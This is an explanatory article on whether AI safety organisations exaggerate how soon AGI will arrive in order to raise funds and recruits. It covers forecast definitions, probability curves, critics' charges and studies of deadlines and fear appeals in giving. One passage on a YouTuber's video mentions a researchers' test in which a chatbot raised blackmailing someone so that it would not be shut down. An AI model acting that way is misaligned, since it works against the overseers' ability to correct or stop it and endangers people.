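# Short AI timelines in AI safety fundraising and recruitment

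## What an AI timeline says, and who uses one to ask for help

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. The term is used mostly in AI safety, a field of research and advocacy that tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. People in the field use timelines to pick research projects, plan careers and decide how fast to spend money, and they also cite them when asking for help. A charity that expects very powerful AI within a few years has a reason to want donations now, and a career adviser who expects the same has a reason to tell a student not to wait. Critics say that AI safety organisations exaggerate how soon powerful AI will arrive because urgency brings in money and recruits. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what the forecasts claim, which is often different from the year people remember.

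### What is supposed to arrive

Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. There is no settled definition, and the forecast dates vary widely depending on which one is used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight versions. One requires systems that can perform "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. A much stricter one, top-expert-dominating AI, requires systems that match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. In a 2023 survey that the review discusses, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires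 businesses to adopt the machines, was 69 years later, in 2116.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. One test is whether AI doubles the rate of technological progress. These effects may come years after AI becomes capable of causing them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity, although software spreads faster than wiring. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

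The vagueness of "AGI" has become a practical problem, because a forecast of "AGI by 2030" means little unless the forecaster defines the term. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition or a test. No test is generally accepted. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reported the same month that AGI came several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

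Short timelines are forecasts that put substantial probability on AGI or transformative AI arriving within about five years of when the forecast is made. A forecast of AGI in 2030 would therefore count as short in 2026, though it would not have in 2020. The threshold has also dropped. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, has observed that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people called a forecast of ten to twenty years short. Some of today's sceptics give dates that would once have been considered alarmist.

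### One forecast, several headlines

Nobody can know the date in advance, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has done this in public more thoroughly than most. He founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting nonprofit behind the widely read scenario AI 2027. In January 2026 he published a probability curve for the arrival of top-expert-dominating AI, his group's definition of AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, who argues for planning across many possible dates, divided that curve into US presidential terms.

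| US presidential term | Chance that AGI arrives during it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| Current, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next, to January 2033 | 35% | 63% |
| The one after, to January 2037 | 13% | 76% |
| Later | 24% | |

Forecasters usually summarize such a curve by its modal year or its median. The modal year is the most likely year, and the median is the year by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival.

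The table allows a rough estimate of the median. The current term supplies 28 points, so reaching 50 takes another 22 of the next term's 35. If those 35 points were spread evenly over the four years, the median would fall in mid-2031. Kokotajlo's median in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* was December 2030. It is a little earlier because his probability curve is already falling by then, which puts more of the term's probability in its early part.

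The mode of his curve is 2028, which falls in the current presidential term, even though the next term is more likely overall. This is because the next term covers more time. In January 2026 the current term had three years left, so its 28 points average just over 9 a year. The next term's 35 points are spread over four years, which averages just under 9 a year. "The most likely time" is therefore 2028 if one counts by year, and 2029 to 2033 if one counts by presidential term.

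"AGI most likely in 2028" and "even odds of AGI by the end of 2030" would both be accurate headlines for this forecast. "AGI probably won't come under this president" would be too, since the table leaves 72% of the probability for later. A more reassuring headline could say that a leading pessimist sees almost a one in four chance of no AGI before 2037. All four come from the same curve on the same day, so a fundraiser and a sceptic could each quote it accurately.

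The headline with 2028 in it is the most misleading, because many people will read it as a prediction that AGI will be here by then. Kokotajlo gave that only a 27% chance. The event cannot happen in the past but can be delayed almost indefinitely, so the probability curve for a timeline tends to rise fast and then decline slowly over decades, with its peak well before the median. Quoting the mode, the single most likely year, therefore makes the forecast sound earlier than quoting the median. Comparing a mode with a median is also misleading. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers had measured its change of mind by comparing an old modal year, 2027, with a new median.

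People who repeat a forecast also tend to leave out its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from that spring that used a demanding definition of AGI. A commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Accounting for that lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40% and moves the date of even odds into the later 2050s, although combining a panel's medians this way is only approximate.

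Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed a different condition, that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible and no government steps in to slow it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gives dates on that basis for a nearer milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. The dates by which they give it a 90% chance of having happened are much further apart, at 2030, 2050 and 2070 respectively. The three are colleagues using the same model and data, yet their forecasts differ enough to make "the AI Futures Project's timeline" an imprecise phrase.

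Kokotajlo's January curve is now out of date. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast conversation from late November, he gives a more than 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, about double the table's figure for much the same milestone. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind, who debates him, has a reputation for long timelines and a median of 2040 for full automation, but still gives roughly a 20% chance of AI that competent before 2029. Whether Erdil also has short timelines depends on whether 20% is "substantial", and it is hard to call that chance negligible for an event that could upend civilisation.

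### Four kinds of statement

Public talk about timelines seldom includes a curve. It mostly consists of sentences, and these differ in how much they commit the speaker to.

A dated point forecast names a time without giving odds. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) reported that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. If AGI is defined, such a forecast can be proved wrong once the time has passed. Other forecasts also get reduced to this form when people repeat them without their qualifications. Patel introduces his November episode by writing that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", meaning AI far beyond the best humans. In the opening minutes, Kokotajlo makes a more guarded forecast about an earlier step. He calls the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not" in 2027 and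 allows that it may take until 2028 or 2029.

A timeline that states a probability by a date, such as a 28% chance of AGI by January 2029, carries more information but is harder to prove wrong. The forecaster gave AGI a better than one-in-four chance of arriving by then but thought it more likely not to, so neither outcome would show that the forecast was wrong. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether someone's percentages are reliable. This is still the most useful kind of timeline for donors and job-seekers, because they can use the number in a decision.

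Another kind of timeline claim is that AGI is "plausible by 2030". *Shrinking AGI timelines*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, concludes that AGI before 2030 is "within the range of expert opinion, even if many disagree", and adds that the forecasts are too unreliable to rule it in or out. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, recalls in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that he argued in March 2025 for a "significant chance" of AGI by 2030. One reader will take such a phrase to mean 5% and another 50%, and almost no event could show it to be false. People can still use it in good faith, because a small chance of a very large harm can justify action. Sarma and colleagues, who endorse no date, write that the possibility of AGI within one to four years is "an argument for urgency", but "plausible by 2030" doesn't help a reader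 decide how much urgency is justified.

A warning without a date commits the speaker to the least. The AI Futures Project, for example, holds that AGI and superintelligence "will eventually be built and might be built soon", so people should prepare for them to arrive early. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the group proposed slowing development so that the world would be ready for superintelligence. The proposal gives 2040 as a target for the delay, not as the group's forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

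How a timeline can be overstated depends on the kind of claim it makes. A point forecast can be too early, and a probability can be too high. "Might be soon" can hardly be wrong in either way, but a speaker can still use it to give an impression that the underlying numbers would not support.

### Who speaks about timelines, and what they want

Research nonprofits such as the AI Futures Project depend on gifts. According to the online wiki entry *AI Futures Project*, the group is funded by charitable donations and grants, including $80,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Campaign groups such as PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, ask for volunteers as well as donations. Research and campaigning overlap. The AI Futures Project publishes forecasts and also lobbies for a slowdown, and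 Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote its scenario and its July proposal, had earlier founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy.

Career advisers and training programmes try to recruit people. 80,000 Hours reviews the forecasts, interviews the forecasters and advises its audience on what work to do in light of them. It also recruits for its own team, and the page for a July 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), carries a notice that the podcast team is hiring. Training programmes offer courses and fellowships to people who want to enter the field. Romeo Dean, another author of the AI 2027 scenario, held a fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy while a student or shortly before.

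Grantmakers already have money and need good proposals for spending it. Some also shape the forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model for Open Philanthropy, one of the most influential timeline models, estimated when the computing power available for AI would match anchors such as the capacity of the human brain, with a median around 2050. An applicant to such a funder may be reading its forecast as well as its priorities.

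AI companies want investment and staff, and predicting that AGI will arrive soon promotes their product. Musser writes that the idea of AGI has "steered trillions of dollars in investment". The companies recruit from the same pool of talent as the nonprofits (Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI before he founded his own group), and their predictions reach the same public. A donor or student who believes that AGI is close may have got that belief from a charity's appeal or from the head of a company that was raising capital at the time.

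## The charge that urgency pays, and what it has to show

Critics who think AI safety organisations exaggerate for money make two different accusations. One is that the organisations predict AGI too early, and the other is that they overstate how dangerous AI is. These are separate questions, since someone might expect AGI in 2060 and think it will probably kill everyone, or expect it next year and think it will be harmless. Evidence that fear of AI brings in donations therefore doesn't show that predicting early dates does.

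### A charge about dates

Jessica Taylor made the accusation about timelines in her July 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She had been a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone. Taylor argued that predictions of near AI attract funding, which gives people who raise money for AI a reason to make it sound close. A project leader who asks for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it, and an AI project is worth more if AI is possible soon.

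Her historical precedent was Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. The Japanese government began it in 1982 as a ten-year effort to build computers that could reason, and spent more than $400 million. It fell far short of its goals. Meanwhile, fear that Japan would take the lead had helped secure funding in the United States, where computer companies set up a joint research consortium and the Defense Department started a large programme on intelligent machines.

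The precedent supports part of Taylor's case. Promising that AI was near raised money in Japan, and the fear that Japan would succeed raised money in America. But that money went to engineers and companies trying to build the technology, from funders who wanted it. An AI safety charity instead asks donors to help make AI safe, and a donor who thinks AGI is two years away might decide it is too late to help.

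Taylor directed the charge at technology executives and AI professors as well as safety researchers. She cited a survey in which, by one commenter's account, 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, the point at which AI improves beyond human control, within ten years. Scott Alexander, who writes a widely read blog, replied in the comments that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the executives' optimism had little to do with them. Another commenter answered that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a new technology extremely dangerous, because they sell advice on how to handle it. That argument applied more directly to AI safety organisations, but it concerned claims about how dangerous AI is rather than how soon it will arrive.

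The dates in dispute were later than the ones people argue about now. Taylor later recalled that around 2017 she was surrounded by people who expected AGI in 20 years. She also objected that some researchers kept their reasons secret because publishing them might help someone build AGI sooner. Outsiders can't check a forecast if the reasons for it are secret. As a partial remedy, one commenter suggested that forecasters publish their probabilities and state how much of their reasoning rests on arguments they are withholding.

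### Charges about danger

The most prominent recent version of the charge came from David Sacks in November 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported his claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Sacks drew on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to a few donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and puts those donors' total giving at more than $1 billion.

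Neither Sacks's argument nor Weiss-Blatt's depends on when AGI will arrive. Weiss-Blatt's writing is also about danger. In *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that a documentary gave Yudkowsky's warnings the same standing as the views of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li.

Sacks's account also reverses the order of events in Taylor's, in which a speaker makes an alarming prediction and money follows. Sacks describes rich people who are already alarmed and pay others to spread the alarm. If he is right, the organisations didn't need to exaggerate to win over their main donors, although they might still have shaped their message to keep those donors.

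His evidence that the spending worked is that 83% of poll respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% in the United States. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of philanthropy's effect. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the fears the billionaires talk about. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, gives some support for this. It reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, who found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. If donors did increase public distrust of AI, most of that distrust is about other harms.

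The sums in these accusations have grown. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to the report, a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The spending figure is nearly six times Weiss-Blatt's, but neither total is evidence that a forecast raised any of the money.

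Left-wing critics make a different argument. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the fear of extinction as an ideological distraction from surveillance and the concentration of computing power, and argues that the investment bubble has inflated that fear further. It bases this partly on the claims that current models are "narrow" and have none of the properties that would make a catastrophe plausible, which are already out of date.

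### Lies, bias and alarming truths

Taylor's word "scam" suggests deliberate deceit. Alexander objected that she was applying it to "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning", and that she would be offended if he called her own essay a lie on the same grounds. Taylor replied that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but that he had run a pyramid scheme either way.

Deceit and bias leave different evidence, so the difference matters to anyone trying to prove the charge, though it may not matter much to a donor who has already given. If a charity's director privately expects AGI in 2045 but writes 2030 in an appeal, that is deceit, and emails or private bets could expose it. But if the director sincerely expects AGI in 2030, partly because everyone at work does and a later date would make the job feel less important, the private and public forecasts will match.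 To prove bias, a critic would then have to show that the director's dates are consistently earlier than those of equally informed people with nothing to gain. Taylor's case rested on incentives, which make bias plausible but can't establish deceit.

A speaker can also mislead without saying or believing anything false, by choosing the most alarming true statement available. In one example from The Philadelphia Inquirer's report, Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, described his video about a chatbot that, in a researchers' test, raised the possibility of blackmailing someone so that it wouldn't be switched off. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail he found deep in the same research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

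Spartz's change made the danger sound worse without changing the date, and it brought him viewers, which doesn't show that it would bring donors. People can also make AGI sound closer, for example by quoting a forecast's modal year and leaving out its later median. Asking readers when they now expect AGI and comparing their answers with the full forecast would detect this. One commenter on Taylor's essay thought the best long-run strategy for an AI expert was to "say only true things, and use connotation and selective focus".

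### Whether urgency brings in money

The charge about dates needs four things to be true. Urgency has to bring in money or recruits, the organisations have to be better off as a result, that gain has to change what they say, and the dates they give have to be earlier than the evidence warrants. If each of these is 70% likely given the ones before it, the whole charge is only about 24% likely.

To show that short timelines raise money, a critic would need to compare appeals that differ only in the date they give. Experiments on deadlines in other kinds of giving offer some guidance. For recruitment, the critic would need to show that short timelines persuade people who would not have joined anyway.

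The size of the field's budget is much weaker evidence. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), a paper from AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies the social effects of algorithms, connects the belief that superintelligence is an urgent problem with where money goes. It mentions $336 million that Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. But a grantmaker already worried about AI will fund work on it whether or not applicants say that time is short.

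That grantmaker may even have favoured later dates, in which case an applicant who tailored a forecast to please it would have made the forecast later. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post apparently by Yudkowsky, describes Open Philanthropy's formerly dominant view as a median of more than 30 years until AI and a less than 10% chance of "utter AI ruin". The writer admits to having been an outsider and asks people who know better to correct the account, but the median he gives fits the one in Cotra's 2020 model for the same organisation.

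### Whether the organisations gain

People who make the charge often point to salaries. In January 2026 Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on an online forum for effective altruists, wrote that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Nate Soares, his co-author on a book about extinction from AI, $235,000. Bouchard argued that if the two suddenly said the risk of extinction was extremely low, donations would probably stop and both would lose their jobs. Bouchard added that their experience isn't much use for other work.

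Bouchard made this argument in a comment on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a November 2025 essay by the co-founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all valuable work. Another commenter had accused the co-founders of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one wants to reach. Bouchard disliked such accusations and used MIRI's salaries to show that the same one could be made against the other side. In a later comment, Bouchard denied claiming that money had shaped Yudkowsky's or Soares's beliefs.

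Several people still thought the argument was weak. Thomas Kwa, who says he earned close to Soares's salary at MIRI as "basically an unproductive intern", compared the figures with pay elsewhere in AI. A researcher on OpenAI's Preparedness team, which studies catastrophic risks, starts at $310,000 to $460,000 and probably gets another $500,000 in shares. If Soares and Yudkowsky could earn as much elsewhere, they have little financial reason to stay worried. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, agreed that Yudkowsky could easily find other work at the same pay. He also admitted that he stood to profit far more from his own views.

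A commenter called David T thought these comparisons missed the real gap, which he saw as the one between people with strong views about AI and people with equally strong views about malaria or factory farming. AI salaries are high on both sides of the debate, and very high compared with research salaries at other charities. On this argument, money gives people a reason to believe that AI is important, whether they expect it to be wonderful or deadly.

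Yudkowsky replied that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency, separately from his salary, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who had been funding an attempt to build powerful AI, that making AI safe might be a problem in itself. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety research was unlikely to finish in time, and MIRI mostly switched to warning the public. Donors tolerated both changes, but each made the message more pessimistic, so neither shows how donors would respond to reassurance.

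All of this concerns how dangerous AI is, not how soon the danger will arrive. If Yudkowsky announced that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but not before 2070, his donors might leave because there was no hurry, or stay because the stakes were the same. The salary argument gives no reason to expect one over the other. A critic of early dates would need to show that organisations that forecast early dates raise more money than similar ones that forecast later dates, after accounting for what they lose in credibility.

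### Whether the gain changes what they say

Alexander's main objection to Taylor was that he could imagine an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. He put this in terms of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. If a critic could find as many pressures towards early dates in a field with no overall bias, finding them should not change anyone's opinion.

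Another commenter supplied much of the material for the opposite essay. In 2019 long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, and people associated short ones with hype. The field had been through "AI winters", periods when funding collapsed after earlier promises failed. Many researchers, especially those who had lived through such a collapse, feared that another would make them lose credibility and money, so predicting a distant date seemed more scientifically respectable. The commenter listed well-known researchers who had said publicly that AGI was far off, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. Another AI safety researcher has since recalled strong pressure from academic peers against taking AGI seriously at all, and thinks it probably delayed their own move into full-time safety work.

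Taylor accepted that there was pressure towards mainstream opinions, including fairly long timelines, but she didn't think she could have written an equally compelling essay about that pressure without lying. She pointed out that a judge doesn't dismiss a case because a lawyer could argue for anything, since some cases turn out stronger than others. Discovering a bias in one direction also doesn't cancel a bias already found in the other.

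Taylor is right that her examples show some pressure exists. Alexander has the better argument about what follows from them, because the charge holds only if the pressures towards early dates outweigh the others, and a list from one side can't show that. He suggested testing this by surveying AI researchers on what they would feel uncomfortable saying. If more of them were afraid to give a late date than an early one, that would help Taylor's case.

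Another test is whether people held their views before they had anything to gain from them. Barnett defended himself by pointing to hundreds of comments and posts from 2023 onwards in which he had doubted the arguments for AI risk, well before he started a company. Bouchard thought similar evidence counted in favour of Yudkowsky, whose core views date from about 2005. The test is better at ruling out a sudden conversion for money than at ruling out bias. Barnett himself thinks friends and colleagues influence people's opinions much more than money does, and that influence can begin long before anyone is paid.

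If groups that give early dates attract more money, they will hire more people and publish more, and the average date that the public hears will get earlier even if nobody changes their mind. Moderates may add to the effect by keeping quiet. One commenter among effective altruists, who expects AI to have growing effects but nothing very strange until the 2030s, thought the prevailing mood was somewhat too aggressive and suspected that many others agreed but didn't think it was worth a big argument. Bouchard made a related point about companies. Microsoft's researchers published a paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and Bouchard questioned whether the company would have published one that called the model's abilities a bundle of shallow tricks.

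### Whether the dates are too early

Taylor wrote that she would have published a very different essay, or none, if she had found the technical arguments for near AGI convincing. Her charge therefore depended on a judgement about AI as well as one about incentives, and later events have counted most against the judgement about AI.

In 2019, one of Taylor's commenters, who worked on practical uses of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, expected an "inevitable crash" in public opinion that would cost legitimate research its funding. Six years later, the commenter wrote in the same thread that "I was way too bearish" about AI's ordinary economic effects, and that the people promoting AI in 2019, "whatever their incentives", had been right that the world was underrating it. Taylor appears to have replied, agreeing that she had underestimated AI progress but still objecting to defending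 exaggeration on these grounds. She also stood by her prediction that AI would not rapidly improve itself into superintelligence by 2037.

Being right about the direction of progress is a lower standard than being right about a date, and scoring the dates means comparing each forecast with what happened. Even a correct date wouldn't show that the forecaster had good reasons for it. A fundraiser who picked 2030 because it sounded urgent would still have misled donors if AGI arrived that year, and an honest forecaster can be wrong. Judging whether a date was earlier than the evidence warranted requires looking at what was known when the forecaster gave it.

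Early-looking dates can have an explanation other than bias. A commenter on Taylor's essay noted that it can be rational to give extra weight to early scenarios when planning, because there is less time to prepare for them. Someone may therefore plan for AGI in 2030 while thinking it probably won't arrive then. A fair reply from Taylor's side is that people should estimate the probabilities before applying those weights. A problem arises when an organisation publishes its planning date as if it were a forecast.

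### The companies' interest in near dates

Taylor's argument fits AI companies better than it fits charities. Like the Fifth Generation project, AI companies ask investors to pay for something they intend to build, which is worth more if it will be ready soon. Some critics think the companies also profit from talk of danger. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts them with the tobacco companies of the 1950s, which responded to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention to possible future risks.

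Sacks made a similar accusation against Anthropic in October 2025, when he said that Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, was using "fear-mongering" for regulatory capture, which means getting the government to write rules that suit one's own business. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it", and noted that the accusation was convenient for some of Anthropic's competitors. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti cites, believes that Anthropic's staff are truly worried but that the company still benefits from their worry.

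Not all the companies want the public to be afraid. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political funds backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump attack AI safety groups as "doomers" who hold back American progress. A company can want to tell investors that AGI is close while telling voters that there is nothing to fear. This is another reason to separate claims about when AGI will arrive from claims about how dangerous it will be.

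All this makes it harder to blame charities for the sense of urgency. A rise in giving after a burst of predictions could be due to the executives' predictions or to the charities' own. Charities also cite the executives' predictions as evidence, as the AI 2027 scenario did. If those executives were exaggerating to raise capital, a charity could repeat the exaggeration in good faith.

The AI safety movement's most influential donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, were also early investors in Anthropic. TNW, a technology news site, points out that whether the field's funding comes from founders' shares, employees' shares or corporate budgets, it comes from "the same handful of companies". If investors become convinced that AGI is near, those shares should rise and their owners will have more to give away. Forecasts of early AGI and larger donations would then occur together even if no charity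 had mentioned timelines.

A fair test of the charge would therefore compare the charities' dates with the companies' dates. In April 2025, the company heads were forecasting AGI within five years, or by about April 2030. Kokotajlo's median in January 2026 was December 2030, about eight months later, although his definition of AGI may have been stricter than theirs. A donor who had listened only to the companies would therefore have expected AGI slightly sooner that January than one who had listened to him, though his forecast has since become earlier.

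## How deadlines change giving and volunteering

A charity that promises to double any donation made by 31 December is setting a gift deadline, the date by which a donor must give. A forecast of AGI by 2030 sets a harm deadline, the date by which the danger is supposed to arrive. A charity can put both in the same appeal. A donor who misses a gift deadline loses something definite, such as the matching money. But someone who hears in 2026 that AGI will arrive by 2030 and waits until 2028 to give hasn't missed anything in particular, though the money may do less good by then.

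Most experiments on urgency and giving have tested gift deadlines. The charge against AI safety organisations depends on donors responding to time pressure, and these experiments measure how much ordinary donors do.

### Procrastination and forgetting

Many people intend to give but never do. A deadline might help by making them decide, and a short one might help more because it leaves less time to forget. Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021), in *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, tested this by writing to 3,276 people chosen at random from the New Zealand electoral roll. They asked each person to complete a five-minute online survey and promised to give $10 to World Vision or the Salvation Army for each one completed. A third of the letters allowed a week, a third a month, and the rest set no deadline.

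| Deadline | Letters delivered | Responses | Response rate | Responses in first three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,063 | 70 | 6.6% | 34 |
| One month | 1,066 | 59 | 5.5% | 21 |
| None | 1,070 | 89 | 8.3% | 41 |

People were most likely to respond to the survey when it had no deadline, less likely when they had a week, and least likely when they had a month. The researchers think that a one-month deadline made people feel they could put the survey off. An earlier version of the paper, *Deadlines, Procrastination, and Forgetting in Charitable Tasks* (2017), suggested that a short deadline and no deadline both signal urgency. The theory behind the experiment was instead that having no deadline might work because people with unlimited time would eventually remember the survey, but only three replies came in after the first month.

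The difference between a one-week and a one-month deadline was 11 people. It is statistically significant in Knowles and colleagues' regression, but the regression estimates uncertainty from only three rounds of letters, and a simple comparison of the two percentages can't rule out chance. The 30-person gap between a one-month deadline and no deadline is better supported.

Short deadlines have worked better when people stood to gain personally. In a 1992 experiment that Knowles and colleagues describe, Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir offered students $5 to fill in a long questionnaire. Among students given five days, 60% returned it, compared with 42% of those given three weeks and 25% of those given no deadline. Charity may be different, or the letters in New Zealand may have served as reminders because they lay around the house. An earlier laboratory experiment by Knowles and Servátka found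 no difference in donations between deadlines of an hour, a day and a week.

*Now or never! The effect of deadlines on charitable giving* (Damgaard and Gravert, 2014) reports a much larger experiment, on gifts of money rather than time. Damgaard and Gravert sent about 62,000 emails and text messages to past donors of a Danish aid charity. If a recipient gave before the deadline, an anonymous donor added a small gift, about $2 for those emailed and $1 for those texted. The deadline was three, ten or 34 days away for emails, and one, three or 34 days away for texts.

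The length of the deadline made no detectable difference to how many people gave. Among text recipients, 3.9% gave under either short deadline and 3.5% under the long one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who gave did so within two or three days, whatever the deadline, which Damgaard and Gravert call a "now or never" effect. The email mailing was large, but only 116 recipients gave anything, nine of them in the group with the long deadline, so even a fairly large effect could have gone undetected.

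Aarhus University's *Longer deadlines make people donate more money* reports that donors gave larger amounts when they had more time. The finding made headlines, but it seems to rest on the same nine donors. In the 2014 figures, email donors with the long deadline gave an average of 417 kroner, against 169 for those with three days. Text donors could only give a fixed 25 kroner, so their donations can't confirm the finding. Damgaard suggests that people who feel pressed quickly agree to give, but give less. This is plausible, but it needs support from more than nine donors.

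Research on deadlines outside charity has also had trouble replicating. A well-known study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found that evenly spaced deadlines set by somebody else reduced procrastination. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”*, published in Psychological Science, repeated one of its experiments with students at a large American university and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance.

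### Attention to whatever is due soon

Another possibility is that people favour urgent tasks simply because they are urgent. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) asked people to choose between two tasks with different rewards and deadlines. ScienceAlert describes an experiment with 124 people, who could write one product review for three chocolates or another for five. When only the reward differed, almost everyone chose five chocolates. The researchers told another group that the three-chocolate review was due within ten minutes, while the five-chocolate review could wait up to 24 hours, and 31% of that group chose the smaller reward. Later experiments with money had similar results.

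The effect was stronger in people who felt busy. It shrank when the researchers reminded participants of the rewards as they chose, according to Ercolano (2018) in *People tend to choose impractical and ineffective approaches to tasks and deadlines*. Donors might therefore respond less to a deadline if the appeal spelled out what their donation would achieve.

None of these experiments involved giving, and their tasks gave people no reason to infer value from a deadline. Government Executive (2018) points out that shoppers who see "only four pairs left!" may infer that the shoes are good. Zhu's team prevented this kind of inference by using tasks such as typing captchas backwards. But a forecast of AGI by 2030 is supposed to inform donors about the value of giving now, so a donor who gives sooner because of it could be responding sensibly to new information rather than showing a bias.

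In a master's thesis, *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, Wu (2024) found the reverse of the mere urgency effect in two experiments. Participants played a computer game for a bonus of up to $1, ordering tasks with different deadlines and point values. They gave too much weight to the points and too little to the deadlines, and lost points as a result.

Wu's design differed from that of the earlier work. Players had many tasks to arrange and were told to earn as many points as possible. The tasks were worth from about 50 to 450 points, whereas one of the original experiments offered a choice between 12 and 16 cents. Wu suggests that people may be more open to false urgency when the rewards are nearly the same. If so, a deadline might sway a donor who is choosing between two similar charities, but it would be less likely to draw a donor away from a cause they think is much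 more important.

### Fear and a way to act on it

Research on frightening messages is more relevant to harm deadlines, because these messages warn of a danger rather than a closing date. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 papers covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder one or none.

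The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. A typical person who received the frightening message ended up ahead of about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The messages worked better when they told people that they could act or that the action would help, when they emphasized that the danger was severe and personal, and when they asked for a one-time action. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

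A newer analysis, *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022), distinguished between reassuring people that the recommended action works and reassuring them that they can do it. Across 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, the average effect was 0.31. Messages that said the action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that didn't say whether it did. Telling people that they were able to act made no significant difference. The two analyses overlap heavily and share an author, Dolores Albarracín, so their similar averages don't independently confirm each other.

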